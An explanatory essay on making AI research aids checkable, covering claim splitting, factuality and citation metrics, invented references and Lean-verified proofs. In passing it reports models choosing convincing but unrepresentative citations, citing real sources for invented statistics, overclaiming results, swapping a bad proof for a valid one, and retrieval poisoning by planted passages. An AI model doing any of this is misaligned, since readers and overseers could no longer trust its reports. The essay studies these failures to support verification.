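# Designing AI reasoning aids whose answers people can check

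## What it means to check an AI's answer

An AI reasoning aid is a system that helps a person reach a judgement by finding evidence, arguing or summarising. Examples include Perplexity, a search engine that writes its answers with a language model, and Elicit, which extracts details from scientific papers and puts them in a table. Usually, a person types a question, and the aid searches a collection of documents and returns a few paragraphs with links. Some of those paragraphs are wrong. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes policies in law, research and healthcare that hold users responsible for the accuracy of what the AI produced. Users can only carry that responsibility if they have a practical way to find out whether an answer is right.

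People can believe an answer because of the system's record or because they judge the support for that particular answer to be good enough. Relying on the record can be sensible. If an aid got 95 of the last 100 questions right, it will probably get the next one right too. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the extreme case of a person who is right 60% of the time and has an AI adviser that is right 99.999% of the time. When unsure, that person should take the advice. But a record supports the same policy for every answer, so people can't use a 95% record to tell which answers are wrong. And for some of the questions people most want help with, such as what will happen in thirty years, there is no record to go by because nobody can score the answers yet.

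The aim of building aids whose answers people can judge on their merits took shape with the first language models that cited sources. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to browse the web and collect passages supporting its answers, mainly so that the people rating those answers would not have to research every question themselves. A few months later, in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues presented DeepMind's GopherCite, which backs its claims with word-for-word quotations because a quotation takes less time to check than a whole web page. *The spectrum* (2022), published the same spring by the research organisation Ought, argues more generally for supervising the steps by which a system works instead of scoring its final results, partly because results are often unavailable and partly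 because a system trained on a score may learn to game it. Its main example is a literature review on iron supplements. It places WebGPT halfway between the two approaches, because WebGPT has recognisable steps but its search strategy is tuned to earn high ratings for the final answer. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) applies the aim to public discussion, proposing provenance tracing, which follows a claim back to the data behind it, and software that flags selective quotation as people read.

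### What checking costs

All of this assumes that checking an answer takes less work than producing it. Sometimes it takes far less. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 83 × 97 is correct takes one multiplication. The gap grows with the size of the number. Some hard computations also produce a certificate, a short record that makes the result quick to confirm. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of prime numbers. Proving that a large number is prime takes a lot of computing, but anyone can check the resulting certificate quickly. Quoted passages are similarly easy to check. Finding the right sentence in a 300-page report may take an afternoon, but confirming that it is there takes one text search.

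Some answers take as much work to check as to produce, or more. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. In his most lopsided example, anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it does people any good would take years.

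A judgement on a whole literature is hard to check, more because of its logic than its length. A single trial can confirm that some trial found a benefit, but to confirm that the trials taken together show a benefit, a reader has to know what other trials exist. Cook notes a related difficulty in proving that a problem has no solution, since it is hard to know whether one has looked hard enough. Wei observes that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a complete list of the relevant trials, compiled beforehand, would similarly make the answer to a medical question easier to check.

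### An invented example

The following example is invented and recurs throughout. A reader asks an AI aid whether a certain supplement reduces migraines. Twelve trials of similar size and quality have tested the supplement. Four showed a benefit and eight did not. The aid answers "yes" and accurately quotes the four favourable trials, with a link to each.

Suppose a reader opens all four links in an AI's answer. Each leads to a real trial, and each quoted sentence is on the page and reports a benefit. The answer's conclusion can still be wrong, even though every citation is accurate. Menick and colleagues found this problem in GopherCite, which could select misleading evidence even from authoritative sources.

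The eight other trials could have dropped out at several points along the information channel, the path from the world to the reader. The query may have skewed the results, since a search for "supplement migraine benefit" will tend to favour papers that mention a benefit. The collection may not hold some of the trials, or the ranking may put the eight on the second page of results. A document may have a positive-sounding abstract and report its null result only further down. At the summary stage, the model may have been given all twelve trials and written up only four. The reader can't tell from the answer alone whether any of these happened, or which.

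This example shows the difference between several terms that sound alike. *Verifiability* is how well a reader can tell whether an answer is right, using what the aid shows and what the reader can look up. *Justified or Just Convincing* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines it slightly more narrowly, as how well a justification lets someone assess an answer's correctness. The migraine answer does badly on both definitions.

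*Legibility* is how easily a reader can follow what the aid shows. The answer here does well on legibility, but that has no bearing on whether it is true. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores the legibility of a model's written reasoning from 0 to 4, and under its rules, reasoning that is confused or goes down wrong paths may still count as legible if a person can follow it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report on legibility but define it differently, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

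An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the answer, and *plausible* if it seems convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing the two and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Even a faithful explanation may not help a reader check the answer. Suppose the aid adds that it answered "yes" because four trials found a benefit, and that this is exactly how it reached the answer. The explanation is legible, plausible and faithful, but it doesn't help the reader find the mistake.

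### When an explanation helps

Fok and Weld developed a theory about this gap for cases where an AI recommends something, perhaps with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. They claim that the explanation improves the decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the recommendation.

A little arithmetic shows why verification matters so much. Let the AI be right with probability *a* and the person, working alone, with probability *h*. A person who can't tell good advice from bad can always accept it, and be right with probability *a*, or always ignore it, and be right with probability *h*. Mixing the two at random does no better than the higher of these. Now suppose an explanation lets the person see at a glance whether the advice is correct. The person keeps the good advice and works out the remaining cases alone, which gives

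*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*.

In Fok and Weld's illustration, an AI that is right only 10% of the time advises two people who are sorting images. Alone, one person is 80% accurate and the other 50%. If they check the AI's answers perfectly, their accuracy rises to 82% and 55%, so even an AI much less accurate than either person helps both. This idealised calculation assumes that checking never fails and that the cases the AI gets wrong are no harder than usual for the person.

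Most explanations that researchers have tested don't offer this kind of check. A common type highlights the words that weighed most in the AI's decision. Fok and Weld show a film review that an AI has wrongly labelled positive, with the praise for the special effects highlighted. The reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlights may accurately show what drove the label, but a reader who looks only at them will agree with it. By contrast, when an AI answers a question about where Einstein was born by highlighting a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence.

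Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation enabled verification, the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain, and three showed a gain that recommendations with confidence scores but no explanation had also produced. The split is striking, but it deserves some caution because Fok and Weld decided which explanations enabled verification after the studies' results were published. The tasks also differ. The five successes include a maze and trivia questions, whereas many of the failures involve predicting things like reoffending, where no explanation could make the outcome certain.

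The maze study also shows the limits of a good explanation. In the study, the AI drew a path to answer whether a maze had a way out. A valid path proves that it does, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't settle the question, since another route may exist. Fok and Weld then imagine a harder task, finding the closest of three exits. They conjecture that drawing the path to the recommended exit would no longer help much, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. Like the single path, the migraine answer shows the evidence for one conclusion when the question calls for a comparison.

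In a more recent experiment that bears fairly directly on the theory, Irons and colleagues asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles. The researchers deliberately made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and another read an explanation written by a second AI.

| What people saw | Answers accepted | Seconds per correct judgement |
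|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 45.8 |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | 64.7% | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 25.4 |

Only 70% of the answers were right, so the people who read explanations accepted too many, and they caught significantly fewer of the wrong ones than either other group. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, so reporting only that figure would have hidden the problem. The explanations were of an unhelpful sort, because the second AI had instructions to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected anyway. The participants were also members of the public with little at stake. Still, the pattern is what Fok and Weld would predict, because people could check the answer against the paragraphs, whereas the explanations gave them reasons to agree with it. In every group, however, people knew they were checking against the right article, while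 the reader of the migraine answer cannot assume that the four trials are the right ones.

### Where errors come from

Whether a check works depends on what caused the error, and it helps to separate honest mistakes, habits learned in training, and deliberate steering.

An honest mistake is a failure to do what the system's training aimed at. Current search-based systems still make many such mistakes. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gave several models identical search results and found that, depending on the model, between 2.6% and 76.0% of answers came from the short snippets on the results page, without the model opening any page. Answers based on snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model had opened a page and cited it. In the migraine case, an aid that skimmed the top few snippets might have missed the eight other trials.

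Learned habits are errors that training rewards. Nakano and colleagues warned that their own procedure encouraged WebGPT to pick references that raters would find convincing, even if those references did not fairly represent the evidence. They expected this to get worse with more capable models, whereas one would hope that honest mistakes become rarer. Zhu and colleagues report a related effect in wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that AI raters had failed to catch from the answer alone. They measured how often the raters caught these errors after reading the model's justification. For one small model, the rate fell from 0.717 to 0.602 after training on comparisons between preferred and rejected answers. They suggest the rate fell because this training made the justifications for wrong answers more fluent. An aid could learn the migraine error in the same way if raters have consistently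 preferred a clear "yes" with four citations to a messy account of twelve trials.

Deliberate steering requires somebody who wants the reader to reach a particular conclusion. That could be an outsider, the company that runs the aid, or in principle the model itself, if it has aims of its own. *Attacks by Content* (2025) discusses attackers who plant passages among the documents a model retrieves, and notes that the model may still answer from the planted passages even when a defence keeps the genuine ones visible. Forethought raises the possibility that AI companies will come to have incentives to shift users' opinions subtly, as advertisers do. Steering is not always clearly distinct from habit. Nakano and colleagues point out that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that training would reinforce this behaviour if the model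 happened upon it. They thought the risk very low for WebGPT, which had no access to forms.

Proposed designs differ in whether they assume that an AI's errors come from honest mistakes, habits learned in training, or deliberate steering. Splitting an answer into separate claims and attaching a source to each works best against honest mistakes, such as a misread figure or an invented reference. Argument maps, which lay out the claims for and against a conclusion, likewise rely on whoever draws the map to include the opposing side. Displaying the model's reasoning steps helps to the extent that training has not taught the model to write steps that merely look good. A search for omitted evidence, or a second AI that reviews the first, can catch a learned habit as long as the checker does not share it. Training models to write checkable answers aims to change the habits themselves. A reader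 facing deliberate steering needs access to evidence that the steering party does not control. Interactive proofs, in which a checker questions a prover that may say anything, are designed to work against an adversary.

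## Breaking an answer into claims that can be checked

If one of five facts in an answer is wrong, the reader can't tell which from a single verdict on the whole answer. A common remedy is to split the answer into atomic claims, each small enough to be true or false by itself, and check them one at a time. Language models now usually do the splitting, and often the checking too.

Suppose the aid's full answer to the migraine question is this:

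> Yes, the supplement reduces migraines. In Trial A, patients had 6 migraine days a month on the supplement, 25% fewer than the 8 they had on a placebo. Trials B, C and D also found a benefit. It may be worth a try.

Software turns this paragraph into a checklist by splitting it into claims and restoring the context each one needs to make sense alone. It then drops the claims nobody could check and sorts the rest by the kind of check they need.

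### From a paragraph to a list of claims

Researchers disagree about how finely to split an answer. The extraction rules in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) break up any sentence that joins facts with "and" or lists them, so the sentence about Trials B, C and D becomes three claims. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) is about retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers from documents it has just fetched. It keeps a list like this one together as a single claim. The choice changes the score. If Trial D had in fact found nothing, three of the four claims about trials would be right under the finer split, but only one of two under the coarser one.

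Pieces of a sentence often make no sense alone. *WildClaims* (2025) gives the example "It was released in 2010", which nobody can check without knowing that "it" is the first iPad. The extractor therefore replaces pronouns with names, but a model that rewrites a claim may also silently correct it, and the check would then pass a statement the answer never made. To prevent this, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has the extractor copy every claim as it stands, including implausible and contradictory ones. The same procedure takes at most ten claims per answer, so some claims in a long answer may go unchecked.

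Dropping statements that can't be checked is partly a matter of fairness. Software that treats every statement as checkable may penalise a model for examples and hypotheticals that were never meant as facts (*DecMetrics*, 2025). *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) drops unattributed opinions, suggestions and speculation. It keeps attributed speculation, because "the lead researcher predicts that the supplement will replace prescription drugs" is a checkable statement about what the researcher said, however unlikely the prediction is. It also drops pure conclusions and summaries. These rules would remove "It may be worth a try" and arguably also "Yes, the supplement reduces migraines", which is the sentence that matters most to the reader.

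The remaining claims need different kinds of check. A reader can look some of them up in a source and recompute others from figures already on the page. A claim about what a program does calls for running the program, and a mathematical claim calls for a proof. Others come down to judgement. For the migraine answer, the list looks like this:

| Claim | Kind of check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in Trial A had 6 migraine days a month on the supplement and 8 on a placebo. | Look up | Passes |
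| 6 is 25% less than 8. | Recompute | Passes |
| Trial B found a benefit. | Look up | Passes |
| Trial C found a benefit. | Look up | Passes |
| Trial D found a benefit. | Look up | Passes |
| The supplement reduces migraines. | Judge | Passes if the checker only looks for support |

Checking the last row should require judging all twelve trials, but a checker that searches for a source backing the claim will find the four trials that support it and stop. Every claim on the list passes whether or not the extractor keeps the conclusion, and the checker never considers the eight trials that found no benefit.

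### Scoring the claims

FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, turned this procedure into a score. They had language models write biographies, split the biographies into atomic claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia. If the evidence supports *S* of an answer's claims and fails to support the other *N*, then

factual precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*).

Precision alone rewards saying very little, since an answer consisting of one safe fact scores 100%. SAFE, from Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2024, adds a measure of recall. Its evaluator rewrites each claim to stand alone, discards claims that have nothing to do with the question, and sends several Google searches per claim before deciding whether the results support it. It then compares the number of supported claims with *K*, the number of facts a reader would want:

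recall at *K* = min(*S* / *K*, 1).

The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (*P*) and recall (*R*), 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). With *K* set to 10, an answer with two claims, both supported, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33. An answer with ten supported claims and two unsupported ones has an F1 of 0.91.

This kind of recall measures how much an answer says, regardless of which facts it includes. With *K* at 5, the migraine answer gets full marks. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead measures recall against a list of reference facts. If that list held the results of all twelve trials, the migraine answer would cover four, for a recall of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.5. These scores describe the answer much better, but someone has to compile the list, and it may have gaps.

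VeriScore (Song and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on the earlier steps and extracts only verifiable claims. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes an extractor that sees each sentence together with the ones before and after it, and an original version that checks the claims against snippets from Google Search. Removing duplicates before the check stops a model from raising its score by repeating itself. Claimify (Metropolitansky and Larson at Microsoft, 2025) deals with ambiguity. For example, "The supplement helped women and men over 50" might or might not include younger women. If the context doesn't settle the meaning, Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence, whereas most extractors would guess.

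By 2026 researchers were reusing these methods in new work. *Beyond Precision*, *WildClaims*, *DecMetrics* and *Precise Information Control* all borrow from VeriScore. How well the splitting works depends a good deal on the model that does it. *Peerify* (2026), which breaks up the comments of scientific peer reviewers, scored extractors by F1 and got 0.915 for GPT-5-mini and 0.707 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The small model's precision was 0.889, which together with its F1 implies a recall of about 0.59, so most of the gap came from the roughly four claims in ten that it missed. *Peerify* used the small model anyway because of cost. A reader who sees a list of ticked claims can't tell that others were left out.

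### Auditing a whole report

Deep research agents search for papers, sometimes run experiments, and write long reports. Even when a report cites its sources, tracing which passage supports which sentence can take hours. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose that agents record these connections as they work. They call an agent auditable if independent reviewers, using only the report, the record and the cited sources, can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them.

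The record takes the form of a graph. Sources lead to reasoning steps, and reasoning steps lead to claims. Each link has a label showing whether one item supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for the other, and links of support also have a strength between 0 and 1. Rasheed and colleagues define four measures for such a system:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to sources, divided by all claims |
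| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim more strongly than a set threshold, divided by all citations |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the report discloses, divided by all conflicts between the sources retrieved |
| Audit effort | Average minutes that an expert needs to verify a claim, given the graph and the sources |

A worked example illustrates coverage, soundness and transparency with an agent that retrieves four sources and makes three claims about whether RAG improves accuracy. When the agent goes straight from sources to claims, coverage is 0.33, soundness is 0.25 and transparency is 0, because the report omits two contradictions. When the agent makes its reasoning explicit, all three scores rise to 1, but this doesn't show how real agents would perform.

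Contradiction transparency is the measure most relevant to the migraine answer, whose coverage and soundness are both perfect. Suppose the aid had retrieved all twelve trials but written up only the four favourable ones. Pairing each favourable trial with each unfavourable one gives 32 conflicts, and the answer discloses none of them, so transparency is 0. But if the search returned only the four favourable trials, there are no conflicts to disclose, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The measure can therefore reveal that the aid left retrieved trials out of its summary, but not that its search missed trials. Audit effort could even be misleading here. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating it automatically by counting the steps and sources behind each claim, so claims that each rest on a single trial would look easy to verify.

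### Claims that a machine can settle

Readers can check some claims without a source. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 6 is 25% less than 8, and if an aid shows the figures behind its percentages, software can check them all. *Forethought* (Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to a model's intermediate work, which takes the form of a program in which each step has a contract that its output must meet. (The system shares its name with the organisation behind *Design Sketches*.) Steps that use fixed rules are correct by construction. When a step uses a trained model, the contract can reject malformed output, but only testing shows how often the output is right.

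Proofs offer the strongest guarantee. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. Readers of an accepted proof don't have to trust the person or model that wrote it.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, organised into 372 families of related results. The model had been working through roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that the release included Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and that more would follow. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports Lean versions of 300 main results for 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. The total of 719 presumably excludes three manuscripts that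 OpenAI withdrew the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts.

Mathematicians have to check the manuscripts without a Lean proof by hand. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area and found seven of interest. Only one had a Lean proof. The share with Lean proofs was still about 42% in late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some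 of the proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean confirms that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but it doesn't check that the statement means the same as the sentence in the manuscript. Suppose the manuscript makes a claim about every even number greater than 2, and a translation error turns it into a formal statement about even numbers that are both greater than 2 and less than 2. No such numbers exist, so the formal statement is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, noted four days after OpenAI's release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

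This check is at least much shorter than reading the proofs. OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, each with a formal proof, in a 249-page document, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A reader checking the translation can skip the proofs and read only the formal statements and the definitions they use. *Updates* (2026), a blog by the Lean hobbyist gasstationmanager, recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and using software to confirm that each proof establishes exactly the statement in the folder.

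A manuscript's proof can be wrong even when its theorem has been stated correctly in Lean and proved there. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a small example. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a false proof of this, which factorises the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 that product is −1, but the polynomial is 1. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write their argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors. The only test of success was whether Lean accepted the result, so a model does better by replacing a bad argument than by translating it faithfully.

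Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a proof OpenAI announced in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not say the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on Lean, provided the formal statement is right, but a mathematician who uses the four-derivative lemma in other work is relying on prose that nobody has checked by machine.

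### What splitting loses

A list of claims gives every item equal weight. Suppose the aid had added "though some other trials found no effect" at the end of a long paragraph of good news. Those words would count toward precision as one more supported claim, even though they should change the reader's conclusion and most readers might skim past them.

Extracting claims also tends to remove hedges. The extraction rules in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* restate phrases such as "may be" as plain factual associations, provided the claim reflects documentation or common knowledge. "The supplement may reduce migraines" could then become "the supplement reduces migraines". A checker might mark a careful sentence as false, or show the reader a stronger claim than the answer made. Extractors that discard speculation avoid this problem but leave hedged claims unchecked.

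The most serious problem is that splitting removes the reasoning that joins the claims. *Fact in Fragments* (2025) criticises fixed splitting methods for following a sentence's grammar at the expense of its intent and structure. Rasheed and colleagues give an example from an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist, Sakana's system for running experiments and writing papers about them. The system tried to make neural network training more efficient without losing accuracy. Accuracy went up, but computation also rose by 23% and running time by 18%. The system's paper still claimed improved training efficiency. Each measurement could pass a check, because the mistake was in calling the combined result efficient.

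An argument map would at least show the link between the measurements and the conclusion, so that a reader could question it. In the migraine answer, concluding "yes" from four favourable trials depends on the premise that those four fairly represent all the trials. The answer never states this premise, so even a perfect extractor would not list it.

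## Tying each claim to a source

A reader with a list of atomic claims still needs a source to check each one against. A link beside each claim saves them from searching for one, but how much they can rely on the link depends on how the aid produced it.

### How aids attach sources

Some methods look for a source after the aid has written its answer, while others start from the source.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
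|---|---|---|
| Citing afterwards | A finished answer | The same answer, with links to pages that a search found for it |
| Writing from retrieved passages | A question and several numbered passages | An answer whose sentences carry passage numbers |
| Selecting before writing | A question and several passages | A few excerpts, and sentences based on them |
| Enforced quotation | A proposed quotation and the source's text | The quotation if the text contains it word for word, otherwise an error |
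| Inserting data by reference | A data table and a sentence with placeholders | The same sentence, with values that software copies from the table |
| Removing passages | A question, several passages and the answer | A measure of how much the answer changes without each passage |

Adding citations after an answer is written works with any system because it needs only the text. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) used a simple version of this, sending each ChatGPT answer to a Google search and attaching the top results. The weakness is that a search that starts from the answer tends to find pages that agree with it.

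In RAG, a model usually writes its answer from retrieved passages. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave their models five numbered passages and told them to use only those passages, end every sentence with exactly one passage number, and reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. A model can break such rules without anyone noticing by writing a sentence from what it learned in training and then adding whichever number looks right.

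A model can first select the excerpts it needs and then write each sentence from them. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) among the methods that produce citations during writing. Selecting excerpts first lets the reader go straight to a sentence or two of the source instead of a whole page. The model can still misread an excerpt, and anything it doesn't select is left out of the answer.

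With enforced quotation, which GopherCite used, software searches the source for the quotation's exact wording. This rules out invented quotations but not misleading ones. If a trial report contains the sentence "We could not confirm earlier claims that the supplement reduces migraines", the quotation "the supplement reduces migraines" will pass the test.

Inserting data by reference protects figures in a similar way. The model names a field in a table, such as the monthly migraine days of Trial A's supplement group, and software fills in the value, 6. The model can't miscopy the number, but it can name the wrong field. If it swaps the supplement and placebo groups, both figures will match the table but the sentence will be false.

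Removing passages tests the citations an answer already has. The aid answers the question again without one passage, and if the answer changes, that passage mattered. Testing twelve passages this way takes twelve more runs. The test can miss a passage the aid used, because if two passages report the same result, the answer may not change when only one is removed.

### Citation precision and recall

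Researchers usually summarise citation quality with two scores:

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

citation recall = claims that their citations support / claims that need a citation

Suppose an answer makes five claims that need a source and gives four citations. Three citations support their claims, one leads to an unrelated page, and the fifth claim has no citation. Citation precision is 3/4, or 0.75, and citation recall is 3/5, or 0.6. As with factual precision, an aid could raise its citation precision by making only its safest claims. Rasheed and colleagues' "provenance soundness" is a form of citation precision.

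Neither score measures whether a claim is true, since a false claim counts as a success if an unreliable page backs it, and a true claim with the wrong link counts as a failure.

A citation can go wrong in three ways. The source may not exist, it may not support the claim, or it may support the claim even though the AI didn't use it to produce that claim. Measuring citation precision and recall detects the first two problems but not the third.

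### Sources that do not exist

In 2023 a New York court sanctioned a lawyer whose brief contained case citations that ChatGPT had invented. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that systems with web search still make up web addresses. They tested ten systems from 2025 on 100 research questions. They counted an address as invented if it didn't load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy.

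By that measure, each system invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of its links. The pooled rate was 10.7% for two deep research agents and 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. The gap comes entirely from Google's agent, which had the highest rate of any system. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5% of its links, although another 6.6% led to pages that had gone offline.

The rate of dead links also varies by field. In a second test, Rao and colleagues asked three models questions from 32 fields and counted all dead links, whether invented or out of date. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, the field of the migraine question.

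These figures are approximate. A real page that nobody archived before it disappeared counts as invented, which raises the estimates. The researchers also left out pages that block automated visitors, most of which turned out to be live.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. In one experiment, giving models a tool for testing addresses cut the share of dead links from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not determine the status of 10% to 20% of links. A smaller model called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged. The experiment measured only whether links worked, so a model could have done well by replacing a dead link with a live page that didn't support the claim.

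References to papers and books are harder to test, because they often have no web address to load. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a *Lancet* study by Topaz and colleagues, who found a fabricated reference in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. Language models may not be responsible for all of these. Other possible causes include deliberate manipulation and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research.

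Invented references also make later checks less reliable. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports that most invented references in manuscripts sent to the preprint server arXiv get past its moderators. It also reports a steep rise since 2024 in references that match no real publication but already have an entry in Google Scholar. A reader who finds a title there can therefore no longer be sure that the paper exists.

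Newer models can invent more references than older ones. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared models that DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen released in 2025 with their 2026 successors, all without internet access. The newer models cited far more references, so the number of invented references per answer rose in every comparison. One suggested explanation is that training with search tools rewards models for citing sources, and they keep doing so without the tools.

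### Sources that do not support the claim

Links from current deep research agents usually lead to real pages on the right topic, but those pages often don't support the claims they're cited for. Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write reports answering 130 research questions, then checked whether each link worked and whether the page was relevant and supported the facts in the sentence. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 94% of links worked and over 80% led to relevant pages. The share of claims with support ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

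The models' cited claims had support less often when they searched more. For GPT-5.4, the share with support fell from about 79% with a limit of two tool calls to 17% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. Throughout, more than 92% of links worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. If so, a long list of references may be a reason to check more carefully.

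The true support rates may be somewhat higher. A language model judged whether the sources supported the claims, after the researchers calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts. The scoring rules also treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it. A writer who meant the citation to cover only the last sentence would seem to have made several unsupported claims.

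In finance, *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) tested four deep research agents from 2025 on reports about large American companies. It also used language models as judges, but it separated claims that the source didn't support from claims that couldn't be checked, for instance because the link led to a generic or constantly changing page.

| Agent | Supported | Not supported | Could not check |
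|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Perplexity | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemini | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| Grok | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% |

All four agents did worse on numerical claims than on descriptive ones. For Grok, the sources supported 50.2% of numerical claims and 61.9% of descriptive ones. These support rates are mostly higher than those Onweller and colleagues reported, but the models, questions and judging methods differ, so the comparison doesn't show that finance is an easier field.

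A 2023 evaluation by Liu and colleagues had already found that popular AI search engines frequently gave inaccurate sources and made unsupported statements, as Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) recount in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*.

### Where the mistakes enter

Many deep research systems divide work among several agents. Searchers summarise web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. Agents can lose or distort a fact or citation at each handover. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced such mistakes in three open-source systems that led a public ranking in May 2026. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

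To find the source of a mistake, they compared each agent's output with the material that agent had received. They looked for statements the material didn't support and for citations the agent had dropped or left incomplete. They also counted it as a mistake if an agent relied on material that came without a citation.

In AI-Q, the researcher agents made mistakes in 70.8% of the sentences sampled, and the orchestrator in only 30.9%. Even so, Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports to the orchestrator. This is partly because many of the researcher agents' notes never reach the report. The tracing method may also contribute, because it works backwards from the report and stops at the first agent that made a mistake. When the orchestrator mishandles a note that was already wrong, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator.

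The kind of mistake also matters to the reader. About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator were citation problems, such as a missing link to a source that did support the sentence. These might waste a reader's time without misleading them. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, 95% of the errors in final reports were unsupported statements. Its orchestrator repeatedly cited real sources for precise statistics it had invented. A reader would have to open the source and look for the number to discover the error.

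Excerpts from single pages were the most reliable material in AI-Q, with mistakes in only 3.8% of them. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator these excerpts instead of the researchers' notes. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1%, and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. The gain in recall is uncertain because each recall figure has a standard error of about four percentage points. Still, the result fits the idea that a sentence is easier to source correctly when the text from the original page has been rewritten fewer times.

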